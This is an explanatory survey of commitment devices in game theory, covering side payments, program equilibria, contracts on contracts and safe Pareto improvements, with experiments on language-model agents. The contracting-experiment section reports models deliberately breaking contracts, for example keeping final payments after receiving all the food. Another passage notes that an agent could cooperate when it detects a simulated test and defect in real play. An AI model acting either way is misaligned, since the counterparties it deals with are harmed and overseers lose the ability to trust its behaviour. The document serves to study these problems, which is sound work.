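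Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if only they could make promises. They prove that two players' promises can support an outcome only if each player gets at least their solo payoff. In the example, each solo payoff is $3, because a player can buy the other's contribution for $1 and get a unit worth $4. The players can't both get $3 from a total of $4. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector who pays 1 for the other's cooperation gets 1 − 1 = 0, no more than from mutual cooperation, so promises can support mutual cooperation.

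By the same test, promised payments can't sustain a cartel in the duopoly where the price is $60 minus total output and each unit costs $30. One firm could make 18 units, pay the other $36 to make nothing, and keep $180, so each firm's solo payoff is at least $180. The two solo payoffs add up to more than the $225 that the firms can earn together. Promised payments can sustain a cartel between firms that sell identical goods and compete on price. Each firm promises that if it undercuts the monopoly price, it will pay its rival half the monopoly profit, which removes the gain from undercutting.

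Promises can do harm even in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues give the example of a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' total payoff is highest, at 3, when the first swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens, which changes their payoffs in that case to −19 and 22. Going straight is now dominant for the first driver, since even a crash gives him −10 rather than −19. The second driver therefore swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the 20, while the total falls to 2.

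Efficient outcomes are easier to support with three or more players. A player can commit to avoiding an action by promising that, if they take it, they will pay each of the others a large sum. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the commitment by promising to return the money. If there are two others, either of them would have to return both payments to cancel it, after receiving only one. Jackson and Wilkie show that two players can get the same benefit from a passive third party that holds their deposits. This fails if the third party sides with one of them, because together they can undo the other's promises.

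Two players can also agree in advance to split the total payoff from every outcome in fixed shares. With equal shares in the shared-good example, each gets $2 if both contribute, $1.50 if one does, and nothing if neither does, so both want to contribute. They still have to agree on the shares, and the promises each could make without the other's agreement affect that negotiation.

### Promising a little at a time

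The driver's promise worked because it was large enough to change the game in one step. Geffner and colleagues therefore limit players to small promises, made over several rounds. In each round, every player can promise to pay another player, or to destroy, up to a fixed amount for each outcome. Everyone sees the promises, and another round follows only if all agree. Otherwise the players choose their actions, bound by the promises made so far.

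In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B.

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| First chooses B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, although both choosing B gives a higher total payoff of 7. With one round of promises, the first player has no reason to offer the second more than 1 for choosing B. An offer of 1 raises the second player's payoff from −3 to −2, which is just enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium. But the second player would then be worse off than with the original payoff of 0.

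Now suppose nobody can promise more than 1 per round. In each of six rounds, the first player promises the second another 1 if both choose B. The payoffs for that outcome go from (10, −3) to (9, −2), (8, −1), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and then (4, 3). The players then stop making promises and both choose B.

The first player would prefer to stop at (9, −2). But if either player departs from the plan, both stop immediately and choose A, which gives each of them 0. This threat is credible because if only one player switches from A, that player gets −2, and a promise of at most 1 is too small to make switching worthwhile.

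The general theorem applies to any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. Non-degenerate roughly means that each player's unused actions are strictly worse than the ones they use, and that small changes in payoffs move the equilibrium only slightly. If a division of the highest possible total payoff gives every player more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap on the promises, the staged procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. Even if players can only destroy money, they can reach any outcome of the original game that everyone strictly prefers to the starting equilibrium.

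Ties cause the exceptions. In one example, both players get 5 in equilibrium, and another outcome would give them 6 each. But the first player has a second action that is just as good in that equilibrium. By making tiny promises, the first player can eliminate that equilibrium and leave only one that pays the first player 9 and the second 2, so the second player has no threat left.

The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, and the proof doesn't give a convenient value for the cap. The players also have to agree on a division to aim for. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gains. They add that a bad result can't be much worse than the original equilibrium, because anyone can end the process after the first small promises.

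Making offers in turn may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that this preserves efficiency better, in one sense, than making offers simultaneously, although Jackson and Wilkie thought that timing would make little difference to efficiency.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also cooperate without payments if each can see how the other has committed to act. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts.

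Suppose Celine and Rowan both submit a program that is candid if the other program is an exact copy of it and bluffs otherwise. Both programs are then candid, so each principal gets $20. If Rowan submits anything else, Celine's program bluffs, and he gets at most $15. Neither principal gains by changing programs alone, even though they meet only once.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* explains that programs can support any play, including random play, that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. In the bicycle game, each principal can guarantee $15 by bluffing. In one equilibrium, therefore, Rowan's program is always candid and Celine's bluffs half the time, for average gains of $25 to her and $15 to him. Being able to read programs doesn't determine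 which of these equilibria the principals will choose, but some commitments can help even if the principals don't choose one.

The copying program is also fragile. If Rowan's developer adds a blank space, the texts no longer match and both programs bluff. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its text. With a small probability it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting move, much as a tit-for-tat player copies the opponent's last move.

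The small probability prevents an endless chain in which each program simulates the other. If it is 5%, a chain between two such programs runs for 20 steps on average before one of them cooperates unconditionally. Each earlier step in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. A program that always bluffed against this one would earn 0.05 × $30 + 0.95 × $15 = $15.75, well below $20.

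*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives programs that support many more outcomes than Oesterheld's, but proves that simulation-based programs can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

### Contracts that refer to other contracts

Some laws and business contracts refer to other laws or contracts in a similar way. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies contracts that make a player's action depend on the other players' contracts. One of its motivating examples is Pennsylvania's income tax, which exempts out-of-state workers if their home state has a reciprocal agreement.

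Contracts that depend on the other party's action can allow more than one outcome, or none. If two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, high prices and low prices both satisfy the contracts. If each promises to charge less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both contracts. Peters and Szentes avoid both problems by making each contract depend on the text of the other contract instead of on the other firm's action.

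A contract that requires a copy of itself must describe its own text. Peters and Szentes give every possible text a number and start with an incomplete contract that has a blank for a number x. It commits the player to cooperate if the other player's contract is the text we get by writing x into the blank of text number x, and to defect otherwise. Suppose this incomplete contract is text number 57. If we write 57 into its blank, the completed contract requires the text we get by writing 57 into the blank of text 57, which is the completed contract itself. If both players sign it, they both cooperate, and if only one signs it, that player defects.

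When the players have no private information, these contracts also lead to a folk theorem. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) shows that outsiders may suffer, using an example of two firms that produce at no cost. Half the customers value the first firm's product at $8 and the second's at $5. The other half value the first firm's at $6 and the second's at $9. If the firms charge $8 and $9, every customer pays the full amount at which they value the product they buy. Without contracts, the first firm would cut its price to $5, win both groups, and raise its average profit per customer from $4 to $5.

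To prevent this, each firm signs a contract that sets its high price if the other has signed the matching contract, and a price of $1 otherwise. A firm that signs a different contract earns at most $2 per customer. Szentes concludes that the law should prohibit contracts on contracts in some settings. A marketplace that lets sellers' agents read each other's pricing programs would face the same danger.

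### Revealing information on conditions

When players have private information, the contracts studied by Peters and Szentes support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) say this happens because the contracts reveal a player's information even to someone who then refuses to cooperate, which weakens the punishment for refusing. In their model, players can instead reveal verifiable information only to those who have made suitable commitments.

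Suppose two countries may fight over territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. The second country would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and the first country considers the two equally likely. The first country offers a share of 0.2, which is enough to satisfy a weak opponent, since it expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting. A strong opponent expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it refuses, and war leaves the first country with an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

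The strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, and the first country would then offer 0.5. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in the strong country's defences. If it would lose 0.15 from an attack there, it would end up with 0.35, so it keeps the inspectors out.

With conditional disclosure, the strong country admits the inspectors only if the first country has committed to offer 0.6 and not to attack the weak point. They avoid war, so the strong country gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the first gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. An unverified claim of strength wouldn't be enough, because a weak country would make the same claim. The condition would be unnecessary if the country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. A strong country would then always do so, and the first country could infer that a country that refused was weak.

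DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any feasible outcome in which every type of every player expects at least what it could secure if the others committed to punish it. Because the players act on verified facts, they don't need an incentive to report honestly, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on bargaining no longer applies. If Celine could prove that the bike is worth $65 to her and Rowan that it is worth $80 to him, they could commit to trade at $72.50. But how much someone values a bike is harder to verify than a physical fact, such as how many tanks a country has.

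DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's program to private information. With a small probability, their version reveals information and cooperates unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit it slightly. It also relies on the assumption that a program can't detect whether it is running in a simulation, because a program that could detect this could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. This assumption is demanding for AI agents that can recognise a test.

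### Agents with enforceable contracts

In early experiments with artificial agents, Haupt and colleagues (2024) studied formal contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents in this line of work as bargaining only over a number in a fixed contract. Later work applied the approach to the video game Minecraft, but the contracts still only adjusted the agents' rewards.

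Wyse and colleagues let language models write their own terms in a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a board of 16 squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each agent starts with two green chips, and the rest of its chips are red for one agent and blue for the other. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. Both agents can finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, each needs chips from the other on another 20, and only one needs the other's chips on the remaining 40.

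In the main version, agents promise to pay for some of each other's later moves but may break these promises. Before starting, they can also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A list of squares that each will pay for. Software makes the payments automatically, and an agent without the necessary chip scores zero.
- An agreement in ordinary language. A judge, itself a language model, reads the negotiation and decides whether it covers each move.
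- A promise to hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal, which software deducts automatically.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves. The table averages over all the models and boards.

| Contract | Share of best joint score | Both agents finish | Agents agree on a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | |
| List of squares | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| Ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 87% |
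| Points for finishing | 78% | 62% | 92% |

Without a contract, agents broke 32% of their promises when the time came to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. With the list of squares, the share of games in which both agents finished rose by 33 to 42 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, and changed by at most 4 points for the other three models.

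The list also helped less when agents swapped chips immediately instead of promising to hand them over later. In that version, both agents finished in 71% of games with the list and 65% without it. This suggests that much of the list's benefit in the main version came from making agents' promises reliable.

The ordinary-language contracts did worst on the boards where each agent needed the other. Both agents finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a list. The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the difference. Under either kind of contract, the agents covered about 2.6 of the four squares they needed per game. They usually arranged more help during the game when they had a list, but with an ordinary-language contract they made about half as many further deals and often cited the contract as a reason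 not to trade.

When only one agent needed help, the list raised that agent's average score by 68% but had no significant effect on the stronger agent's score. In only 6% of these games, both agents scored more than they could have without interacting, so the stronger agent's principal would have little reason to sign. Contracts over points let the weaker agent give points in exchange for help, but both agents gained in only 10% of games.

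These contracts could be very lopsided. The stronger agent did better when it could see how dependent the other was. With GPT-4.1, it gained a net 12.9 points when both agents could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could.

All six models date from 2025, and five of them played each board only once with each kind of contract. Newer models may plan better routes, so contracts may improve their results less.

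### Agents whose contracts nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on contracts without enforcement. A customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments, then alternate between payment and production for 11 weeks. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and deliveries can go missing.

To test how well models keep contracts, apart from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave 180 ready-made contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the comparison below, the models are the caterers and the customer is a program that keeps its side of the contract unless the caterer breaks it first.

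| Caterer | Breaks the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The program's 2.8% comes from bad luck, since no caterer can deliver food without ingredients. Opus and Sol earned more than the program by breaking contracts, while Gemini broke them but earned less. One Opus caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

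As a customer, Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by keeping the final payment after receiving all the food. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly by another language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate. The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to comply was 95% as when it was 55%.

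Sajja and colleagues told the models to maximise their own payoff in a single deal. Withholding the last payment is the best way to do that, so these rates don't show how often the models would break promises under other instructions. When the researchers told the agents not to be the first to break the contract, or that they would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These instructions also lowered the agents' payoffs, so a principal who cares only about profit has a reason to omit them, and the other party can't rely on instructions it doesn't see.

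### Deposits and bad terms

A deposit that is forfeited if a party breaks the contract can make the contract worth keeping, and staged payments reduce the deposit needed. Suppose a caterer makes ten deliveries at $100 each. A customer who owes the full amount at the end can gain $1,000 by refusing to pay. A customer who owes $100 after each delivery can withhold only $100 at a time, so a deposit slightly above $100 makes refusing unprofitable, even after the last delivery. The caterer must also post a deposit, because it would gain by not delivering if ingredients came to cost more than the payments. A clause that adjusts the price to the cost of ingredients would reduce the deposit the caterer needs to post.

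Deposits don't help agents negotiate better terms. In Sajja and colleagues' 162 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 159 times but never included a contingency clause, such as one that lowers the payment if a delivery falls short. Only 77.4% of the contracts had at least a 95% chance of being fulfilled. Agents added contingency clauses when encouraged to, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

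In 15.1% of cases, the models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal. These failures were concentrated in the two most unpredictable settings. In one of them, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Enforcement makes such mistakes more harmful, because a principal cannot back out of a losing contract once its agent has signed it.

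## Improving a game whose outcome nobody can predict

Binding agreements help only if the parties can agree on terms, and the parties may fail to do so if each expects to win without an agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives another version of Chicken, in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission as its agent. If only one country sends its army to demand the desert, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither demands it, each gets 1. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −5.

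Suppose each country thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the desert and a 10% chance of war. Each expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. No settlement can give both countries that much, because their payoffs add up to at most 2. At least one must be wrong, but neither has reason to think the mistake is its own. A country may also pretend to be confident to get better terms. And since Chicken has several equilibria, with no accepted way to choose between them, the countries may have no idea what their agents will do.

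### Agents who fear a harmless clash

Each country can also leave its army at home and send only its leader, with or without a demand for the desert. An armed country would invade an unarmed one, giving the invader a payoff of 5 and the unarmed country −5. Keeping an army for defence and making no demand is therefore better than either unarmed option, whatever the other country does, so by default neither agent goes unarmed.

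Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries forbid their agents to raise an army. If both agents then demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets a payoff of 1. But the countries tell their agents to value this outcome at −5, as if it were a war.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs by default | Agents' payoffs in the new game | Countries' payoffs in the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
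| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents have the same reasons as before to demand the desert or hold back. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5, and otherwise nothing changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original game would have. Two countries that each expected 1.3 now expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, so both can sign even though they still disagree about who will win.

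Each country's instructions have to depend on the other's, because an agent that always went unarmed would invite an invasion. Each country can tell its agent to play the new game if the other agent has the same instructions, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions form a program equilibrium for any safe Pareto improvement if each principal's default payoff is no lower than the payoff the others could hold it down to.

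### The two assumptions

The argument relies on two assumptions about the agents:

- They never play strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
- They play games of the same form in the same way. Two games have the same form if relabelling the actions and converting each player's payoffs by a formula m × old payoff + b, with m positive, turns one into the other.

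The two assumptions require only that the agents clash in the new game if they would have gone to war in the original one. They don't specify how likely war is.

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) apply the same reasoning to a designer who decides which game other people will play. In their example, each payoff in a new version of Chicken is twice the original payoff plus 4. If every original payoff is above −4, each outcome is better for both players in the new version than in the original. The designer can therefore compare the two games without picking an equilibrium, whereas mechanism designers often compare games by their best or worst one.

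Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two principals each deploy a robot, and the robots work best if they choose the same project. The first robot can steal from a resource that the second manages, and the second can guard the resource or leave it open. By default, the first robot steals and the second guards. If the first principal commits its robot to not stealing, the second robot has no reason to guard.

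| Projects chosen by the two robots | Players' payoffs by default | Players' payoffs without stealing | Value the first robot is told to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

The last column is necessary because the ban on stealing also changes the dispute over projects. Project 1 would now give the first player at least as high a true payoff as project 2, whatever the second robot chose. The first robot might therefore insist on project 1, which could leave the second player worse off than before the ban. Telling the first robot to use the old values prevents this. A player who can commit alone might prefer to impose its favourite outcome, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that others may retaliate against a commitment that leaves them worse off.

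### Token games

Bobbesia cannot easily check that Aliceland's agent really fears an unarmed clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that an observer can check afterwards by watching what the players do. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions. Another is to play a token game, in which each player writes down a word and both reveal their words together. The words mean nothing in themselves, but the players have committed beforehand to act in the real game according to what they write.

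*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which the second driver can also concede.

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding gives the second driver 0, while swerving gives at least 1, so conceding is strictly dominated. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. If each driver expects 5, they can't agree on a fixed outcome, because they would need a total of 10.

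In the token game, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve". The drivers use lotteries and payments to make each payoff equal to 2.5 plus half the old payoff.

| First and second driver write | Old payoffs | New payoffs | How the drivers produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
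| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

The lottery in the first row is worth 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 to each driver. In the other rows, the first driver starts with 8 and the second with 0, and the table shows what each has after the payment.

The token game has the same form as the original without the option to concede. If the other driver dares, swerving used to be better by 10 and is now better by 5. If the other driver swerves, daring used to be better by 2 and is now better by 1. Since both differences halve, their ratio stays the same. A driver who is sure of getting 5 still gets 5, and every other payoff rises.

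The drivers still crash sometimes. In the desert example, war disappeared because the agents feared a clash that did not harm their principals. Here the drivers choose for themselves, so daring must remain dangerous for them.

Without the option to concede, no such token game exists. When one driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, neither could then do better without the other doing worse, so the payoffs 5 and 1 would have to stay the same for both drivers. A formula m × old payoff + b that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so the crash would stay at −9.

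### Lotteries, burning money and transfers

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper uses only lotteries over the original outcomes. In its example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, they get 5 and 0. If both only announce claims, they get 2 each, and if both send navies, they get −10 each. Claiming the whole seaway instead of the disputed part is a dominated action. But if both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5.

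The token game converts each payoff to 0.6 times the old one plus 2. To replace 5 and 0 with 5 and 2, for instance, the countries draw lots between 8 and −1, with probability 2/3, and −1 and 8, with probability 1/3. War improves from −10 to −4, which they produce with an even chance of war and of joint control. (The paper prints −5.5, but the formula gives −4.)

Lotteries alone can't improve the game with the option to concede. Without payments, the outcome worth 1 to the first driver and 5 to the second is Pareto optimal, so its payoffs must stay the same. Since 1 lies between the first driver's other payoffs, any formula that raised some of them would lower others. Only the second driver could gain, but any lottery that makes a crash less bad for the second driver also makes it less bad for the first.

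The first driver can solve this by promising to burn money, that is, to destroy some of their own payoff. For example, the token game could move each of the second driver's payoffs a quarter of the way towards 5, which raises the −9 for a crash to −5.5. When both write "dare", they crash with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 the first swerves while the second dares. This is worth −6.5 to the first driver and −5.5 to the second, and the first then burns 2.5, returning to −9. The first driver gains nothing from the arrangement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game where lotteries alone fail, burning money can benefit only one player.

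Transfers between players are more powerful because they can help even when no action is dominated, provided the payoffs are slightly uneven. Suppose the second driver can't concede, but daring against a swerver is worth 6 to the first driver instead of 5. The highest total payoff is now 7, when the first driver dares and the second swerves. A token game can raise the first driver's payoffs from −9 to −6, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 3.6 without changing the second driver's.

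### Selling the risk to an outsider

In ordinary Chicken, where daring against a swerver is worth 5 to either driver, transfers between the drivers can't help. But the drivers can sell an outsider a certificate that pays out if both choose to dare. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they commit to both swerve on the road, which gives them 3 each, and then make payments based on what they wrote. If the first wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", the second pays the first 2, for payoffs of 5 and 1. If both wrote "dare", each pays 12 to whoever holds the certificate, so both end up with −9 without having crashed.

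The drivers sell the certificate before they play. A buyer who expects each driver to dare one time in six values it at 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. At that price, each driver gets an extra 1/3 in every outcome. If the buyer's estimate is right, the drivers' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game offers.

The buyer profits only if both drivers dare, so the buyer must have no way to influence them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest hiding the price until after play, because it could reveal how the buyer expects the drivers to behave. If nobody is willing to estimate the odds, two groups playing separate games can swap certificates. All of this assumes that money can compensate for any outcome and that the drivers can pay, which limits its use in high-stakes cases such as war.

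### When improvements exist and how common they are

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The surviving outcomes in the table are those left after repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions. The conditions apply to two-player games, and an improvement must also make someone strictly better off in at least one case.

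| Tool | When an improvement exists | Share of random games |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | Some outcome or lottery is at least as good for both players as every surviving outcome | 7.5% |
| New instructions to agents | The full game contains a smaller game that matches the surviving one action for action, with outcomes at least as good | 6.4% |
| Token game with lotteries | No surviving outcome is Pareto optimal, or in some cases if only one pair of payoffs is | 9.0% |
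| Token game with burning | No surviving outcome is Pareto optimal, or only one pair of payoffs is and it includes a player's highest surviving payoff, if that player could also get less | 10.6% |
| Token game with transfers | No surviving outcome has the game's highest total, or some player gets the same payoff in all those that do, and this is that player's highest or lowest surviving payoff but not the only one | 46.3% |
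| Token game with an outside buyer | The surviving outcomes have different totals, or a removed outcome has a higher total | Not in the experiment |

Token games with lotteries add little to what players could achieve by agreeing on one outcome. The high figure for transfers probably overstates how much they would help in real bargaining, because random payoffs almost never tie. In a dispute over a fixed sum, many outcomes have the same total, and transfers then fail as they do in ordinary Chicken. In 71% of the games where transfers helped, only one player could gain.

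An improvement can also be hard to find. Checking whether new instructions to agents could improve a game is NP-complete, and so is checking whether promises to avoid certain actions could improve it. But a fast algorithm exists for token games with lotteries, burning or transfers.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether principals who do have beliefs about each other would choose such improvements out of self-interest. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may expect the other's program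 to give way and so submit one that accepts only the principal's favourite slot.

A renegotiation program adds a few steps to whatever program a principal would otherwise have used, its default program:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that result with the same Pareto improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it sticks to the default.

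If both assistants would replace mismatched slots with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

Adding these steps doesn't make a principal worse off. The result is the same as before if the other program doesn't renegotiate or would choose a different improvement, and at least as good if both would choose the same one. This holds for almost any beliefs, as long as the principal is sure that other programs won't treat its program worse just because it allows renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a principal who expects to do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate.

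The principals still have to settle on the same improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable results. The first principal's program could accept slot 1 and any result that is no better than slot 1 for either principal. The second principal's program could do the same with slot 2. Both sets include slot 3, so the principals meet in slot 3 at the latest. If the second program also accepts slot 1, the first principal can still get a payoff of 3.

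Each program must be able to adjust its set to the other's, because adding slot 3 unconditionally could lead to slot 3 even when slot 1 was available. Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that principals have no reason to refuse programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling game and also 1 in ordinary Chicken, where a crash gives −9. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that two sides using such programs would avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The proof doesn't guarantee more than this minimum payoff.

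Token games with transfers can't help in ordinary Chicken, but renegotiation can, because it takes the default programs as given and changes only the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that players who can prove what they would have done by default can also improve Chicken, along with any other game that has a surviving outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. But a driver has more reason to dare if he knows that a crash will be replaced with something harmless.

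### Whether play stays the same

The assumption that agents play games of the same form alike rests on theory, because such games have the same equilibria and the same dominated actions. Real agents may respond to other features of a game. For example, a commissioner told to treat an unarmed clash as a war knows that nobody will die in it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying agents according to the new payoffs, but that works only if agents care mainly about their pay. Agents also do not always avoid actions that give them a lower payoff. Some of the models in Malenfant's experiments helped a colleague even though doing so reduced their own payoff.

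If the desert commissions make more demands once war is impossible, the countries' total payoff can't fall, because the payoffs in every outcome of the new game add up to 2. But a country that would have got 2 may now get 1, so the improvement is no longer safe.

The principals may cause the same problem themselves. In the new game, demanding the desert is the dominant strategy under the countries' own payoffs, because a country gets 1 instead of 0 if the other also demands it and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. A country that has signed the agreement would therefore like to replace its commissioner with a more stubborn one. Either the agreement has to prevent such replacements, or the countries have to appoint their agents before they know that an improvement will be available.

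The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that a party might set before joining an improvement. The first is that the other side makes the same demands it would have made if the party had refused to join. The second is that the other side makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the party would refuse. For example, a negotiator might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to join, though it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a refusal. Its demand would meet the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

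A surrogate goal is a new aim that an AI system gives its successor so that opponents threaten that aim instead of the original one. If the system commits to its demands before adopting the goal, it may demand too much, because the resulting threats won't target anything it cares about. A successor that already has the goal would suffer from those threats, so it has a reason to be careful about what it demands.

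The Center also identifies weak points in the argument for renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that principals commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. If one side commits first, or can't check this, it may fear that its willingness to renegotiate will encourage tougher demands. The Center adds that the version that uses sets of acceptable results needs revision because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

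### Choosing among improvements

Players who agree to improve a game may still disagree about how, partly because they disagree about who will win. In the game with the option to concede, the drivers could use transfers to give each of them 1 more than before in every outcome, instead of halving the old payoffs and adding 2.5. A driver who expects to win would prefer this, because winning would give 6 instead of 5. A driver who fears a crash would prefer the original proposal, because a crash would give -2 instead of -8. One driver could also demand the whole extra 2.

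Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this happens in their random games, assuming that both players consider all surviving outcomes equally likely. With new instructions to agents, the players preferred the same improvement in 97% of the games where both could gain, compared with only 37% with token games and transfers. Token games and transfers work most often, but they also lead to the most disagreement. Players with different beliefs would probably agree even less often. If they can't agree, they play the original game.
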